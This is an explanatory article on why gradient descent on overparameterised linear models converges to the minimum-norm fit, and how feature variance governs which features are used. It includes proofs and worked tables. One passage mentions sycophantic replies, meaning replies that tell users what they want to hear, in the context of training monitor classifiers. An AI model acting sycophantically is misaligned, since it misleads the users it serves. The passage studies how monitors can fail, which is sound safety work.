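# Minimum-norm bias of gradient descent in linear models, and the features it leaves unused

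## What is a linear model with more weights than data, and why does its training need explaining?

A linear model predicts a number by multiplying each of several measurements, called features, by a fixed coefficient, called a weight, and adding up the products. A model of flat prices might use floor area and distance from the city centre as features. One weight would then be in euros per square metre and the other, probably negative, in euros per kilometre. Training means finding the weights from examples whose correct answers, called labels, are already known.

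When a linear model has fewer weights than training examples, there is usually one best setting of the weights, and any sound training method finds it. An overparameterised model has more weights than training examples, so infinitely many settings can reproduce every label exactly. These settings may rely on different features and disagree about new cases, and the training algorithm determines which one the model ends up with. An algorithm's implicit bias is its tendency to reach one kind of fit when others match the training data equally well. This bias also determines which features the model leaves unused.

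### The model, the loss and the algorithm

For a case with feature values x₁, …, x_d, a linear model with weights w₁, …, w_d outputs w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, or wᵀx for short. In their machine-learning textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) stack the feature values of n training cases into a data matrix X, with one row per case and one column per feature, and the labels into a column y. The product Xw lists the model's outputs on all the training cases. An interpolating solution is any w for which Xw = y, so that every output equals its label.

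The squared loss measures how far a given w falls short of that. It takes the difference between output and label on each case, squares it, and averages:

L(w) = (1/2n) ‖Xw − y‖²

The double bars stand for the Euclidean norm, or length, of a vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The ½ is there only to simplify the algebra. The loss is zero for an interpolating solution and positive for every other w.

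Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. It starts from some w, often all zeros, works out the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and moves every weight a little way downhill. Then it repeats. For the squared loss one step is

w_{t+1} = w_t − α Xᵀ(Xw_t − y)

where α is the step size, into which Hardt and Recht fold the factor 1/n. Each weight therefore moves in proportion to the model's current errors multiplied by the values of that weight's own feature. Stochastic gradient descent is a cheaper variant that computes each step from a single randomly drawn case, or a small batch of them.

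Ridge regression changes the loss to ‖Xw − y‖² + λ‖w‖², where the positive number λ sets how strongly large weights are penalised. However many features the model has, the only minimiser is w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where I is the identity matrix. With this penalty, the model generally no longer fits its training data exactly.

### One training case, infinitely many fits

Two weights and one example are enough to show the difficulty. Let the only training case have feature values 3 and 1 and the label 10. Every pair of weights with 3w₁ + w₂ = 10 fits it perfectly, and these pairs form a straight line in the plane of possible weights. Take three of them and try each on a new case whose feature values are 1 and 3:

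| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Output on (3, 1) | Contributions of the two features | Output on (1, 3) | ‖w‖² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 10 | 9 + 1 | 6 | 10 |
| (2, 4) | 10 | 6 + 4 | 14 | 20 |
| (0, 10) | 10 | 0 + 10 | 30 | 100 |

Weights that fit the training case can disagree by any amount on the new case. The weights 128.75 and −376.25 also fit the training case exactly, and they give −1000 on the new case. Hardt and Recht show more generally that if there are more weights than training and test cases combined, then (barring coincidences among the cases), for any random labels given to the test cases, some setting of the weights fits both those labels and every training label. They acknowledge that nobody would train a model that way, but the result means that a training loss of zero is not, on its own, evidence about anything outside the training set.

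Adding weights to a model gives it more ways to fit the same data equally well. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) note in *Deep learning*, a survey of the statistical theory, that with d weights and n examples, the best fits form a flat space of at least d − n dimensions. With a million weights and a thousand examples, there are at least 999,000 independent ways to change the weights without changing any training output.

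The loss is zero at all of these points, so we can't use its value to choose between them. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) point out in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that the curvature of a linear model's loss is also the same at every exact fit. Comparing how sharply the loss curves around each solution, which people who study neural networks often do, therefore doesn't help either. In the small example, the loss is a straight trough with a level floor along the line 3w₁ + w₂ = 10 and walls that are equally steep along its whole length.

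Which fit training reaches depends on where it starts and how it moves. Gradient descent from zero ends at (3, 1), the fit with the smallest norm. This is an instance of a general result that *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) credits to Engl and colleagues in 1996. Another algorithm may stop somewhere else on the line. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep-learning theory, notes that methods that rescale each coordinate by its past gradients can change which solution training reaches at zero training error, as well as how fast it gets there. Martens (2025) extends the argument to neural networks in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, and urges researchers to choose optimisers partly for the kind of solution they lead to.

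Bartlett and colleagues call the preference "implicit" because it is a by-product of the method and isn't written into the objective. Ridge regression is the explicit counterpart. On the small example with λ = 1, it gives weights of about 2.73 and 0.91, and an output of 9.09 where the label is 10. It gives up some fit for smaller weights, whereas gradient descent gives up none. For this reason, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, a philosophical study of these explanations, reserve "regularisation" for methods that sacrifice fit and use "inductive bias" where the algorithm only chooses among solutions that fit equally well. Much of the technical literature is looser and calls the second case "implicit regularisation" too.

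### Shares, and what it means to ignore a feature

The three fits in the table differ most clearly in how much of the output comes from each feature. A feature's share is its weight times its value, divided by the whole output. On the training case, the weights (3, 1) give the first feature a share of 90% and the second 10%, while the weights (0, 10) give the second feature 100%.

The shares add up to one, but a single share can be negative or greater than one. The weights (4, −2) also fit, for example, and give the first feature a share of 120% and the second −20%. The shares also depend on the input. With the weights (3, 1), each feature contributes 3 to the output for the new case (1, 3), although the first feature contributed nine tenths of the training output.

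A trained model ignores a feature if the feature predicts the label but changing it by an amount normal for that feature hardly alters the model's output. With weights (3, 1), setting the second feature to zero on the training case lowers the output from 10 to 9, while setting the first to zero lowers it from 10 to 1. The weights (10/3, 0) fit the training case just as well, but with them the output stays at 10 whatever the value of the second feature. A model can therefore ignore a feature to different degrees, and it ignores the feature completely when the weight is zero.

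Many features should have a weight of zero because they don't predict the label. Grosse's lecture notes on neural-network training, *A Toy Model*, give the example of the pixels at the border of images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Those pixels barely vary and contain no signal, so a model loses nothing by not using them. The second feature in the small example, however, would fit the label by itself with a weight of 10. A near-zero weight looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires going back to the data, for instance by training a model on the doubtful feature alone and checking whether it predicts the label.

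A language-model experiment from 2026 contains both kinds of feature. In *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a project that drew on Redwood Research's automated tools, the experimenters fine-tuned a language model (trained it further on labelled examples) to separate Spanish computer code from English prose. The language of a passage and whether it was code fitted the labels equally well. When tested on Spanish prose and English code, the model sorted the passages by language. It did not use whether a passage was code, although that feature had been fully informative in training. The topic of a passage was uninformative by design, because both classes drew on the same list of programming topics, so nothing was lost if the model didn't use it.

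This is a practical worry for classifiers that monitor other AI systems. Suppose that every sycophantic reply in a training set, meaning one that tells users what they want to hear, answers a user who is seeking approval. A classifier trained on that set may learn to detect such users and miss sycophancy towards everyone else.

### Variance and the directions of the data

How much the model relies on a feature depends heavily on the feature's variance, which is the average squared distance between its values and their mean. Doubling a feature's scale multiplies its variance by four. Scale can be arbitrary. Grosse points out that a length may be given in feet or in miles, and switching from miles to feet multiplies the variance by about 28 million without adding any information.

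Variance also has a meaning for combinations of features. Consider four cases with two features each:

| Case | x₁ | x₂ | Position along the diagonal, (x₁ + x₂)/√2 | Position across it, (x₁ − x₂)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 2.12 | 0.71 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2.12 | −0.71 |
| C | −1 | −2 | −2.12 | 0.71 |
| D | −2 | −1 | −2.12 | −0.71 |
| Variance | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The four points lie in a narrow band along the rising diagonal. Both features have a variance of 2.5, but the variance along the rising diagonal is 4.5, nine times the variance of 0.5 along the falling diagonal. These are the largest and smallest variances in any direction, so the two diagonals are the principal directions of the data.

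The covariance matrix Σ has the variances of the features on its diagonal and their covariances (how much they vary together) off it. The variance along a unit vector u is uᵀΣu. The principal directions are the eigenvectors of Σ, which Σ scales without rotating, and the variances along them are the corresponding eigenvalues. If the features are uncorrelated, the coordinate axes are principal directions; otherwise, the principal directions mix the features.

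So it makes sense to count a direction as a feature. In the table, the sum of the two measurements is a large-variance feature and their difference is a small-variance one. A label that depended on the difference would depend on something that hardly varies, even though each measurement varies a good deal. The 3-and-1 example has only one training case, so there is no variance to compute, and the values 3 and 1 stand in for a large-scale feature and a small-scale one.

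### Why this came to matter for large models

The older advice in statistics was to avoid having more weights than data. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, summarises it as using a model no more expressive than the task needs, or adding an explicit penalty on complexity. Neural networks did well without following either part, and Zhang and colleagues showed how poorly existing explanations accounted for this. They trained an image-recognition network with about 1.65 million weights on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR10, a benchmark with ten classes. Without data augmentation or a penalty on the weights, it correctly classified every training image and 85.75% of the test images. When they replaced the labels with random ones, the network again reached 100% on the training images, but only 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing would give.

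The network could therefore memorise pure noise, so a limit on what it could express did not explain its success on the true labels. Zhang and colleagues then asked the same question about linear models, where one can work out the answer with algebra. They asked whether all the perfect fits predict new data equally well and, if not, what distinguishes the good ones. Grosse recommends checking first whether a puzzle about neural networks already arises in linear regression.

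Knowing which fit the algorithm reaches does not show that the fit is good. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that writers on the subject tend to assume it is by calling small-norm solutions "simple". They know of no theorem that ties the low norm of an individual model to good prediction. In an earlier experiment on MNIST by Zhang and colleagues, a minimum-norm fit built on the raw pixels had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After a preprocessing step, the norm rose to 390, but the error halved.

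On a simple count, large language models do not have more weights than data during their initial training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, puts Qwen2-72B, from 2024, at about 96 training tokens (word-sized pieces of text) per weight. Its data page *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio of training data to active weights in openly available language models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Fine-tuning, however, often adjusts billions of weights on a few thousand examples.

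Even when there are more examples than weights, the data may not determine the weights. If we add the case (6, 2) with label 20 to the small example, then (30, 10) with label 100, and a thousand more in the same proportion, each one only repeats the equation 3w₁ + w₂ = 10, so the line of perfect fits doesn't change. The Spanish code and English prose have the same problem. As long as language and code go together in every training passage, the labels remain equally compatible with both, however many such passages we add.

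## Why does gradient descent end at the minimum-norm solution?

Each step of gradient descent changes the weights by a linear combination of the training inputs, so weights that start at zero are always such a combination. Only one such combination fits every label, and it has the smallest norm of all the exact fits. The proof uses little more than Pythagoras' theorem, and the earlier single training case, with feature values 3 and 1 and label 10, illustrates each step.

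### Every step is a combination of training inputs

A step of gradient descent subtracts αXᵀ(Xw − y) from the weights. Write x⁽ⁱ⁾ for the feature values of training case i and eᵢ for the model's current error on it, its output minus its label. Multiplying out gives

Xᵀ(Xw − y) = e₁x⁽¹⁾ + … + eₙx⁽ⁿ⁾

Each gradient descent step adds a multiple of each training input to the weights. The set of all sums of such multiples is the span of the training inputs. The span contains zero, and adding two vectors in it gives another vector in it, so weights that start at zero never leave it. Throughout training, w = Xᵀa for some list a of n numbers, one per training case. With a million weights and a thousand cases, the training inputs and a thousand numbers determine all the weights.

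In the small example, every step is a multiple of (3, 1), so the first weight is always three times the second. With a step size of 0.05, the weights go from (0, 0) to (1.5, 0.5), then (2.25, 0.75), then (2.625, 0.875). The outputs are 5, 7.5 and 8.75, and each step halves the remaining error.

### Only one exact fit lies in the span, and it is the shortest

To find the exact fits in the span, substitute w = Xᵀa into Xw = y. The result is XXᵀa = y, which is n equations in n unknowns. The entries of XXᵀ are the dot products of pairs of training inputs. If no training input is a combination of the others, this matrix has an inverse, and the only solution is

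w* = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

In the example, XXᵀ is 3² + 1² = 10, so a = 1 and w* = (3, 1).

If the inputs aren't independent, as when we add the case (6, 2) with label 20, XXᵀ has no inverse, but there is still only one exact fit in the span of the inputs. Suppose there were two, and call their difference v. Both fits give the same outputs, so Xv = 0. The difference is also in the span, so v = Xᵀb for some b, and ‖v‖² = bᵀXv = 0. The two fits are therefore the same. The general formula is w* = X⁺y, where X⁺ is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. *Gradient Flow Implicitly Regularizes to the Minimum-Norm Solution in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (Batra, 2025) checks that X⁺ equals Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ when the inputs are independent.

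The formula also gives the minimum-norm solution without gradient descent. Zhang and colleagues obtained their minimum-norm fit to MNIST by solving XXᵀa = y. The matrix XXᵀ took up 30 gigabytes, but a workstation with 24 cores solved the system in under three minutes.

Now take any other exact fit and write it as w* + u. It gives the same outputs as w*, so Xu = 0, which means that u is perpendicular to every training input. It is then perpendicular to w* as well, because w* is a combination of training inputs. By Pythagoras,

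‖w* + u‖² = ‖w*‖² + ‖u‖²

Every other exact fit is therefore longer than w*. For the fits in the example:

| Exact fit | Difference u from (3, 1) | Squared norm | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (0, 0) | 10 | 3.16 |
| (10/3, 0) | (1/3, −1) | 10 + 1.11 | 3.33 |
| (0, 10) | (−3, 9) | 10 + 90 | 10 |

*Implicit regularization* (2022), a course chapter from NYU Tandon, describes this geometrically. The path from the origin meets the set of exact fits at a right angle, which is the shortest way to reach it. The exact fit that ignores the second feature has a weight vector only 5% longer than (3, 1), but gradient descent from zero doesn't end there.

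### How large the steps can be

All this assumes that training does reach an exact fit, which depends on the step size. From one step to the next, the list of errors e = Xw − y changes by the rule

e_{t+1} = (I − αXXᵀ)e_t

Along an eigenvector of XXᵀ with eigenvalue s, each step multiplies the error by 1 − αs. The error dies out only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so α must be positive and smaller than 2/s. The largest eigenvalue sets the tightest limit:

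0 < α < 2/s_max

Sutherland's lecture notes, *Implicit Regularization* (2023), give the full proof for finite step sizes. The same condition appears in *Uncertainty Quantification for Landweber Iteration with Randomized Normal-Operator Approximation* (2026), a paper on reconstructing signals from indirect measurements.

The only eigenvalue in the example is 10, so the step size must be below 0.2 for training to converge. A step size of 0.1 reaches (3, 1) in one step. With 0.15, the output overshoots to 15, falls to 7.5, rises to 11.25 and eventually settles at 10. With 0.25, the output goes to 25, then −12.5, then 43.75, and diverges. The weights still keep their ratio of three to one as they diverge; after the third step they are (13.125, 4.375). The step size affects whether and how fast training converges, but not which exact fit it converges to.

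Gradient descent converges most slowly along directions with small eigenvalues, because a step size small enough for the largest eigenvalue makes little progress along the smallest. Sutherland's bound on the number of steps depends on how far apart the largest and smallest eigenvalues are. If training stops early, the weights are still in the span but may be well short of w* in the slow directions.

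### Starting from other weights

Weights that start at w₀ can reach only w₀ plus some combination of the training inputs. Any part of w₀ that is perpendicular to all the training inputs stays exactly as it was. The limit is

w_∞ = w₀ + X⁺(y − Xw₀)

By the same Pythagorean argument, this is the exact fit nearest to the starting point. *Alternating Minimization, Proximal Minimization and Optimization Transfer Are Equivalent* (2015) states the result in this form. The minimum-norm solution is the special case where the starting point is zero.

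Suppose training in the example starts at (0, 4). The output on the training case is then 4, which is 6 too low. Adding c times (3, 1) to the weights raises the output by 10c, so training adds 0.6 times (3, 1) and ends at (1.8, 4.6). This solution is 1.90 away from the start, while the minimum-norm solution (3, 1) is 4.24 away. With the same data and algorithm, the second feature now contributes 46% of the output on the training case, compared with 10% when training starts from zero.

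The starting point matters most for directions absent from the training data. If a feature is zero in every training case, its part of the gradient is always zero, so its weight never moves. If that weight starts at zero, the model ignores the feature. With a random start, a pixel that is blank in every training image keeps its random weight, and a smudge on that pixel in a new image changes the output by an arbitrary amount. Training does adjust the weight of a feature that is constant but not zero, because that weight shifts all the outputs together. Subtracting each feature's training mean before training turns constant features into zeros.

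The same thing happens in medical imaging, where gradient descent can reconstruct a picture of the body from X-ray measurements. Some patterns in the picture don't affect the measurements. *CNN-based regularisation for CT image reconstructions* (2022) points out that the iteration can't change the part of the initial guess made up of these patterns, and that this part is most likely wrong.

Starting near zero isn't always a good substitute for starting at zero. Suppose a million weights start at random values with a standard deviation of 0.01, and there are a thousand training cases. The part of the initial weights that training can't change has about 999,000 dimensions and a squared length of about 100. Each initial weight is tiny, but together they can outweigh everything the model learns.

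### Fine-tuning from earlier weights

When a linear model is fine-tuned, w₀ is the weights from an earlier run, and X and y are the new data. The second term in the formula for the limit is then the minimum-norm solution of a regression whose labels are the old model's errors on the new data. Fine-tuning to convergence therefore makes the smallest change to the weights that fits the new labels.

Fine-tuning doesn't change the model's output on an input that is perpendicular to all the fine-tuning inputs. Suppose the old weights are (0, 4) and the only fine-tuning input is (3, 1). On the input (1, −3), the output is −12 both before and after fine-tuning. A model trained only on (3, 1), starting from zero weights, would output 0.

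Fine-tuning can therefore reach a training loss of zero and still leave an unwanted habit in place. Suppose the old weight of 4 on the second feature was a mistake, and the new data consist of the case (3, 0) with label 9. Fine-tuning gives (3, 4), which fits the new case exactly but leaves the mistaken weight at 4, because the second feature is zero in the new data. The weight can change only if the feature is nonzero somewhere in the new data, and even then it may move in the wrong direction, as it did when it rose in the run from (0, 4) to (1.8, 4.6).

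A small change in the weights can still stop the model from fitting its old data. For example, weights of (3, 1) fit the original case. Fine-tuning them on the case (1, 3) with label 10 moves them to (3.4, 2.2) and raises the output on the original case from 10 to 12.4. Repeatedly alternating between the two cases moves the weights toward (2.5, 2.5), which fits both. This procedure is called alternating projections, since each round of training moves the weights to the nearest point that fits one of the data sets. *A residual-iteration framework for alternating projections between affine subspaces* (Thao, 2025) shows that the procedure is a form of gradient descent on a squared loss, and relates its speed to the angle between the two sets of solutions. In this example, each full cycle reduces the error to 36% of its previous value.

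### Stochastic gradients, momentum and a vanishing penalty

Bartlett and colleagues observe that any procedure that fits the data exactly and keeps its weights in the span of the training inputs ends at the minimum-norm solution. To see whether a change to the algorithm preserves this result, one can check whether it ever moves the weights out of the span.

Stochastic gradient descent meets this condition, because a step that uses one case or a small batch is still a combination of training inputs. The random order of the cases changes the path the weights take. But if the step size is small enough, the steps shrink to nothing as training approaches an exact fit, because all the errors are zero there. Sutherland warns that this doesn't extend to every kind of noise. Some privacy methods, for example, add random noise to each weight's gradient, and part of that noise will be perpendicular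 to the training inputs. No later gradient corrects that part, so it stays in the weights unless further noise happens to cancel it.

Momentum adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one. If training starts at zero with no previous step, every earlier step lies in the span, so adding a fraction of one keeps the current step there too. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) covers both common versions, Polyak's heavy ball and Nesterov's acceleration. The argument would fail if the momentum were left over from training on other data, because the first step could then leave the span. Thao proves the same limit for the conjugate-gradient method, which also reuses earlier steps and usually converges faster.

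Gunasekar and colleagues' argument also works for any other loss that is smallest when the output equals the label, such as the Huber loss, which grows more slowly than the squared loss for large errors. Each training case still adds a multiple of its own input to the gradient. The logistic loss, common in classification, has no minimum at any finite output, so the weights grow without limit and the result takes a different form. Adam, a widely used optimiser, rescales each coordinate separately, so its weights can leave the span of the inputs.

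Ridge regression reaches the same solution from another side. For any penalty λ, one can rewrite its solution as

w_λ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y

The ridge solution w_λ lies in the span of the training inputs for every positive λ, and it approaches w* as λ shrinks to zero. In the example, w_λ is (3, 1) times 10/(10 + λ), which is about (2.997, 0.999) when λ is 0.01.

With a ridge penalty, the starting point eventually stops mattering, because ridge regression has only one minimiser. Each step also subtracts αλw, which multiplies the part of the weights outside the span by 1 − αλ, or 0.9995 when α = 0.05 and λ = 0.01. When training starts from (0, 4), the error on the training case roughly halves in the first step, but the part of the weights outside the span takes about 1,400 steps to halve. Someone who fine-tunes with a small penalty and stops once the loss is low will therefore keep nearly all of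 that part.

### From inverse problems to neural networks

The result comes from the study of inverse problems, where the goal is to recover a hidden cause from indirect measurements. In the 1950s, Louis Landweber proposed a method for this that is gradient descent on the squared loss. The 1996 proof by Engl and colleagues comes from a textbook on the subject. As Thao restates it, their theorem covers problems with infinitely many unknowns, where a best fit may not exist. When none exists, the norm of the weights grows without bound.

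In that field, running the method to convergence was often a bad idea. The lecture notes *Regularization of Inverse Problems* (2020), which share their title with the 1996 book, explain that tiny measurement errors can cause huge errors in the minimum-norm solution. A standard remedy, the discrepancy principle, is to stop as soon as the misfit is about as large as the measurement noise, because fitting the data any more closely would mean fitting the noise.

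Neural networks seemed to break that rule. In *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014) trained networks with one hidden layer on images and increased the size of that layer. On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough to classify every training image correctly, but test error kept falling as they added more. They saw no significant overfitting even when 5% of the labels were random. They suggested that the optimiser was finding solutions of low complexity, perhaps low norm, but did not know which measure of complexity was right. Conjugate gradients on the full training set gave almost identical results, so the randomness of stochastic gradient descent was an unlikely explanation.

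Two years later, Zhang and colleagues wrote out the span argument for linear models. NYU Tandon's chapter credits them with a written proof but calls the fact "probably folklore". Gunasekar and colleagues then asked which other algorithms have a limit that is as simple to describe. They found that when gradient descent trains a linear model with the squared loss, which exact fit it reaches depends only on the starting point, not on the step size, momentum or batch size. For several of the other algorithms they studied, the limit depends on the step size or the momentum.

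## How does a feature's variance decide how much the model uses it?

If several features carry the same signal, the minimum-norm solution divides the output among them in proportion to their variances, so a feature with three times the scale of another contributes nine times as much. If a small-variance feature carries a signal that no other feature has, gradient descent learns to use it, but slowly and with a large weight. Whether a model ignores a small-variance feature therefore also depends on whether another feature carries the same signal and how long training runs.

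### Scaled copies of one signal

Suppose that feature i always equals a_i z, where z is a signal that all the features share and a_i is the feature's scale. Let the label be cz for some constant c. Every training input is then a multiple of the vector a = (a₁, …, a_d). The minimum-norm solution is a combination of training inputs, so it is a multiple of a too, and only one multiple fits the labels:

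w_i = c a_i / (a₁² + … + a_d²)

Feature i contributes w_i a_i z to the output. Dividing by the whole output, cz, gives its share:

share of feature i = a_i² / (a₁² + … + a_d²)

The scale enters twice: a larger feature gets a larger weight, and the model then multiplies that weight by the larger value. The variance of feature i is a_i² times the variance of z, so the shares are proportional to the variances. For two features:

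| Ratio of scales | Share of the larger feature | Share of the smaller feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 to 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 3 to 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 10 to 1 | 99% | 1% |
| 100 to 1 | 99.99% | 0.01% |

To contribute an amount q to the output when z = 1, a feature of scale a needs a weight of q/a, which adds q²/a² to the squared norm. *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) attributes the preference for large features to their ability to express the same data with smaller coefficients. In the example with values 3 and 1 and label 10, getting the whole output from the first feature gives a squared norm of 100/9, or about 11.1. Moving a tenth of the output to the second feature lowers the squared norm to 10, because the first small contribution from any feature adds very little to it. A method that minimised the sum of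 the absolute weights would leave the second feature's weight at zero.

Training for longer doesn't change each copy's share of the prediction, because the weights stay proportional to a throughout. A ridge penalty doesn't change the shares either, because it shrinks all the weights by the same factor.

The choice of units affects how much the model uses each feature. If one column gives a length in miles and another gives the same length in feet, the model relies almost entirely on the column in feet. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation would make the model use both columns equally. But Grosse warns that standardising can amplify features that carry no signal, such as the border pixels of MNIST.

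### Many small copies count as one large feature

When a model has k copies of a feature of scale b and a single feature of scale a, the copies' combined share is kb² / (a² + kb²). One feature with k times the variance of a single copy would have the same share. In the 3-and-1 example, nine copies of the small feature would have a combined share of one half, and a hundred copies would have 92%.

Correlated features can share a high-variance direction even if they aren't exact copies of each other. If k features each have variance v and every pair has correlation r, the variance along the direction in which they all rise together is v(1 + (k − 1)r). For a hundred features with a correlation of only 0.1, that is 10.9 times the variance of a single feature. For example, the count of any one common word is weak evidence of a passage's language, but thousands of these counts change together when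 the language does. Individual variances can therefore be misleading about which signals are large.

Repeating a signal across many features helps when it is the right signal. Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2019), in *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression*, simulated a case where the correct answer is always 1 and the labels are noisy. Each feature was 1 plus a random fluctuation with a variance of 0.01. With 10 training cases, the test error of the minimum-norm solution kept falling as they added features far beyond 10. Every feature contains the same constant, so the solution can put a small weight on each one and the fluctuations average out.

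Copies of a feature that match it only on the training cases do harm. In another example from the same paper, the inputs are evenly spaced points on an interval, the features are waves of increasing frequency, and the correct answer is again 1 everywhere. With 10 points and 100 waves, ten of the waves equal 1 at every training point, but only one of them is constant. The minimum-norm solution gives each of the ten a weight of 0.1. Their contributions add up to 1 at the training points but cancel to 0 halfway between neighbouring points. Muthukumar and colleagues describe the signal as "bleeding" into the false copies. The minimum-norm solution spreads out label noise in the same way, which helps because it weakens the noise. It can't treat signal and noise differently, because the labels are the only information it uses about either.

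### What happens when the large copy fails

Suppose that the correct output is 10, and that one of the features stops following the signal once the model is in use. It might read zero, like a broken sensor, or reverse its sign. The sharing rule gives the resulting outputs:

| Scales in training | Large feature reads zero | Large feature reverses | Small features read zero | Small features reverse |
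|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 1 | −8 | 9 | 8 |
| 10 and 1 | 0.1 | −9.8 | 9.9 | 9.8 |
| 3 and nine copies of 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

When the large feature fails in the first two rows, the small feature is still enough to give the correct answer. A model trained on the small feature alone would output 10. The model trained on both features instead follows the large feature, and its output is close to the wrong answer. By the definition used here, a model trained with scales of 10 and 1 ignores the small feature, because that feature predicts the label perfectly but reversing it changes the output by only 2%.

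Only test cases in which the two features disagree can show which one the model relies on, and new cases from the same source as the training data won't include them. If the small feature is the unreliable one, relying on the large feature makes the model more accurate when the two disagree.

### A small feature that nothing else can replace

Most features aren't copies of each other. To handle the general case, one can split the data matrix into separate directions with the singular value decomposition:

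X = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each vᵢ is a unit vector in the space of features. If the features have mean zero, these vectors are the principal directions of the training data. The unit vector uᵢ lists where each training case lies along vᵢ, up to a common scale. That scale is the singular value σᵢ, and σᵢ² equals n times sᵢ, the variance along the direction. The minimum-norm solution in these terms is

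w* = (u₁ᵀy/σ₁)v₁ + (u₂ᵀy/σ₂)v₂ + …

where the sum leaves out directions with a singular value of zero. The number uᵢᵀy measures how much of the pattern in the labels lines up with direction i. To turn it into a weight, the solution divides by σᵢ. When the model computes its outputs on the training cases, it multiplies by σᵢ again, and the two cancel. After complete training, a direction therefore accounts for the same part of the labels whether its variance is large or tiny.

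We can check this with the four cases from the first section, (2, 1), (1, 2), (−1, −2) and (−2, −1). If the label is the first feature minus the second, the labels are 1, −1, 1 and −1, and the only exact fit has weights (1, −1). The model then relies entirely on the falling diagonal, which is the direction with the smaller variance. It doesn't use the direction with the larger variance, because that direction is uncorrelated with these labels.

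Adding a single counterexample to a pair of copies has the same effect. In the 3-and-1 example, suppose a second training case has feature values (3, −1) and label −10. The only weights that fit both cases exactly are (0, 10), so the second feature's share rises from 10% to 100%. These weights have a much larger norm than (3, 1), but gradient descent minimises the norm only among weights that fit the labels.

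A large weight amplifies errors in measuring the feature. If a feature varies by only ±0.1 while the label varies by ±1, it needs a weight of 10, so a measurement error of 0.05 moves the output by 0.5. Fitting the weights also divides label noise by σᵢ. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) show in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* that after complete training, label noise adds an expected squared error of τ²/(ns) to the weight along a direction, where τ² is the variance of the noise. This error is a hundred times as large for a direction with a variance of 0.01 as for one with a variance of 1.

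A large weight error along a low-variance direction matters less if the direction also varies little in new cases, because the model then multiplies the error by a small value. The error does more harm when the direction hardly varies in the training sample but varies more in new cases, which is typical when there are about as many training cases as weights. Grosse simulated a regression with 50 features of equal true variance and between 1 and 200 noisy training cases. The test error of the minimum-norm solution peaked at 50 cases, where the smallest nonzero singular value of the data was closest to zero. A small ridge penalty removed most of the peak.

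A model trained to an exact fit neglects a low-variance feature only when other features can replace it on the training cases. With few training cases, other features can partly replace nearly any feature, and the model mostly learns the directions whose variance is above a threshold called the effective ridge and mostly doesn't learn the rest.

### Large-variance directions come first

Few people train a model until nothing changes any more, and at any earlier point, variance matters even for features that nothing can replace. Let η be the step size when the gradient is an average over the n training cases, so that η is n times the α used earlier. In these terms, each step multiplies the remaining error along a direction with variance s by 1 − ηs. After t steps from zero, training has therefore fitted the fraction

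1 − (1 − ηs)^t

of what it will eventually fit along that direction. With η = 0.1:

| Variance s | After 50 steps | After 500 steps | After 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 39.5% | 99.3% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |

A feature with a tenth of the scale has a hundredth of the variance and takes about a hundred times as many steps to learn. Nam and colleagues derive the corresponding formula for an idealised case with unlimited training data and very small steps. It is 1 − e^(−st), where t is now training time.

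A low training loss doesn't show that the model has finished learning the slow directions. Grosse's analysis splits the loss into one term for each direction, and the terms for directions with large variances disappear first. Suppose 99% of the initial loss comes from a direction with a variance of 1 and the rest from one with a variance of 0.01. After 50 steps, the loss is below 1% of its initial value, but the model's weight on the second direction has reached only a twentieth of its final value.

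A model can even rely on one feature for much of its training and drop it later. Imagine 200 training cases in which the label is always ten times the second feature. In 198 of them, the features are (3, 1) with label 10 or (−3, −1) with label −10, in equal numbers. In the other two, the first feature has the wrong sign: (3, −1) has the label −10 and (−3, 1) has the label 10. The only exact fit is (0, 10), and gradient descent with η = 0.1 approaches it like this:

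| Steps | Weights | Share of the first feature on (3, 1) | Output on (3, −1), where the label is −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (2.86, 1.29) | 87% | 7.3 |
| 50 | (2.48, 2.45) | 75% | 5.0 |
| 200 | (1.45, 5.59) | 44% | −1.3 |
| 1,000 | (0.08, 9.75) | 2% | −9.5 |

Early in training, the model uses the features almost as it would if they were exact copies, and nearly 90% of its output comes from the first. The direction that separates the exceptions from the other cases has a variance of only 0.036, so learning it takes hundreds of steps. By step 50, the loss has fallen by about 98%, but the model still gets both exceptions wrong.

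Learning the high-variance directions first helps when they contain the signal. In one of Grosse's examples, every feature is an independent noisy measurement of the same target, and the labels are noisy too. All the features share the signal, so it adds up along one direction of large variance, while the measurement noise is spread over many directions of small variance. Gradient descent learns the signal quickly and overfits only later. Whitening the data, which rescales every direction to a variance of 1, makes the training loss fall much faster, but only because the model fits the noise sooner, and it overfits badly.

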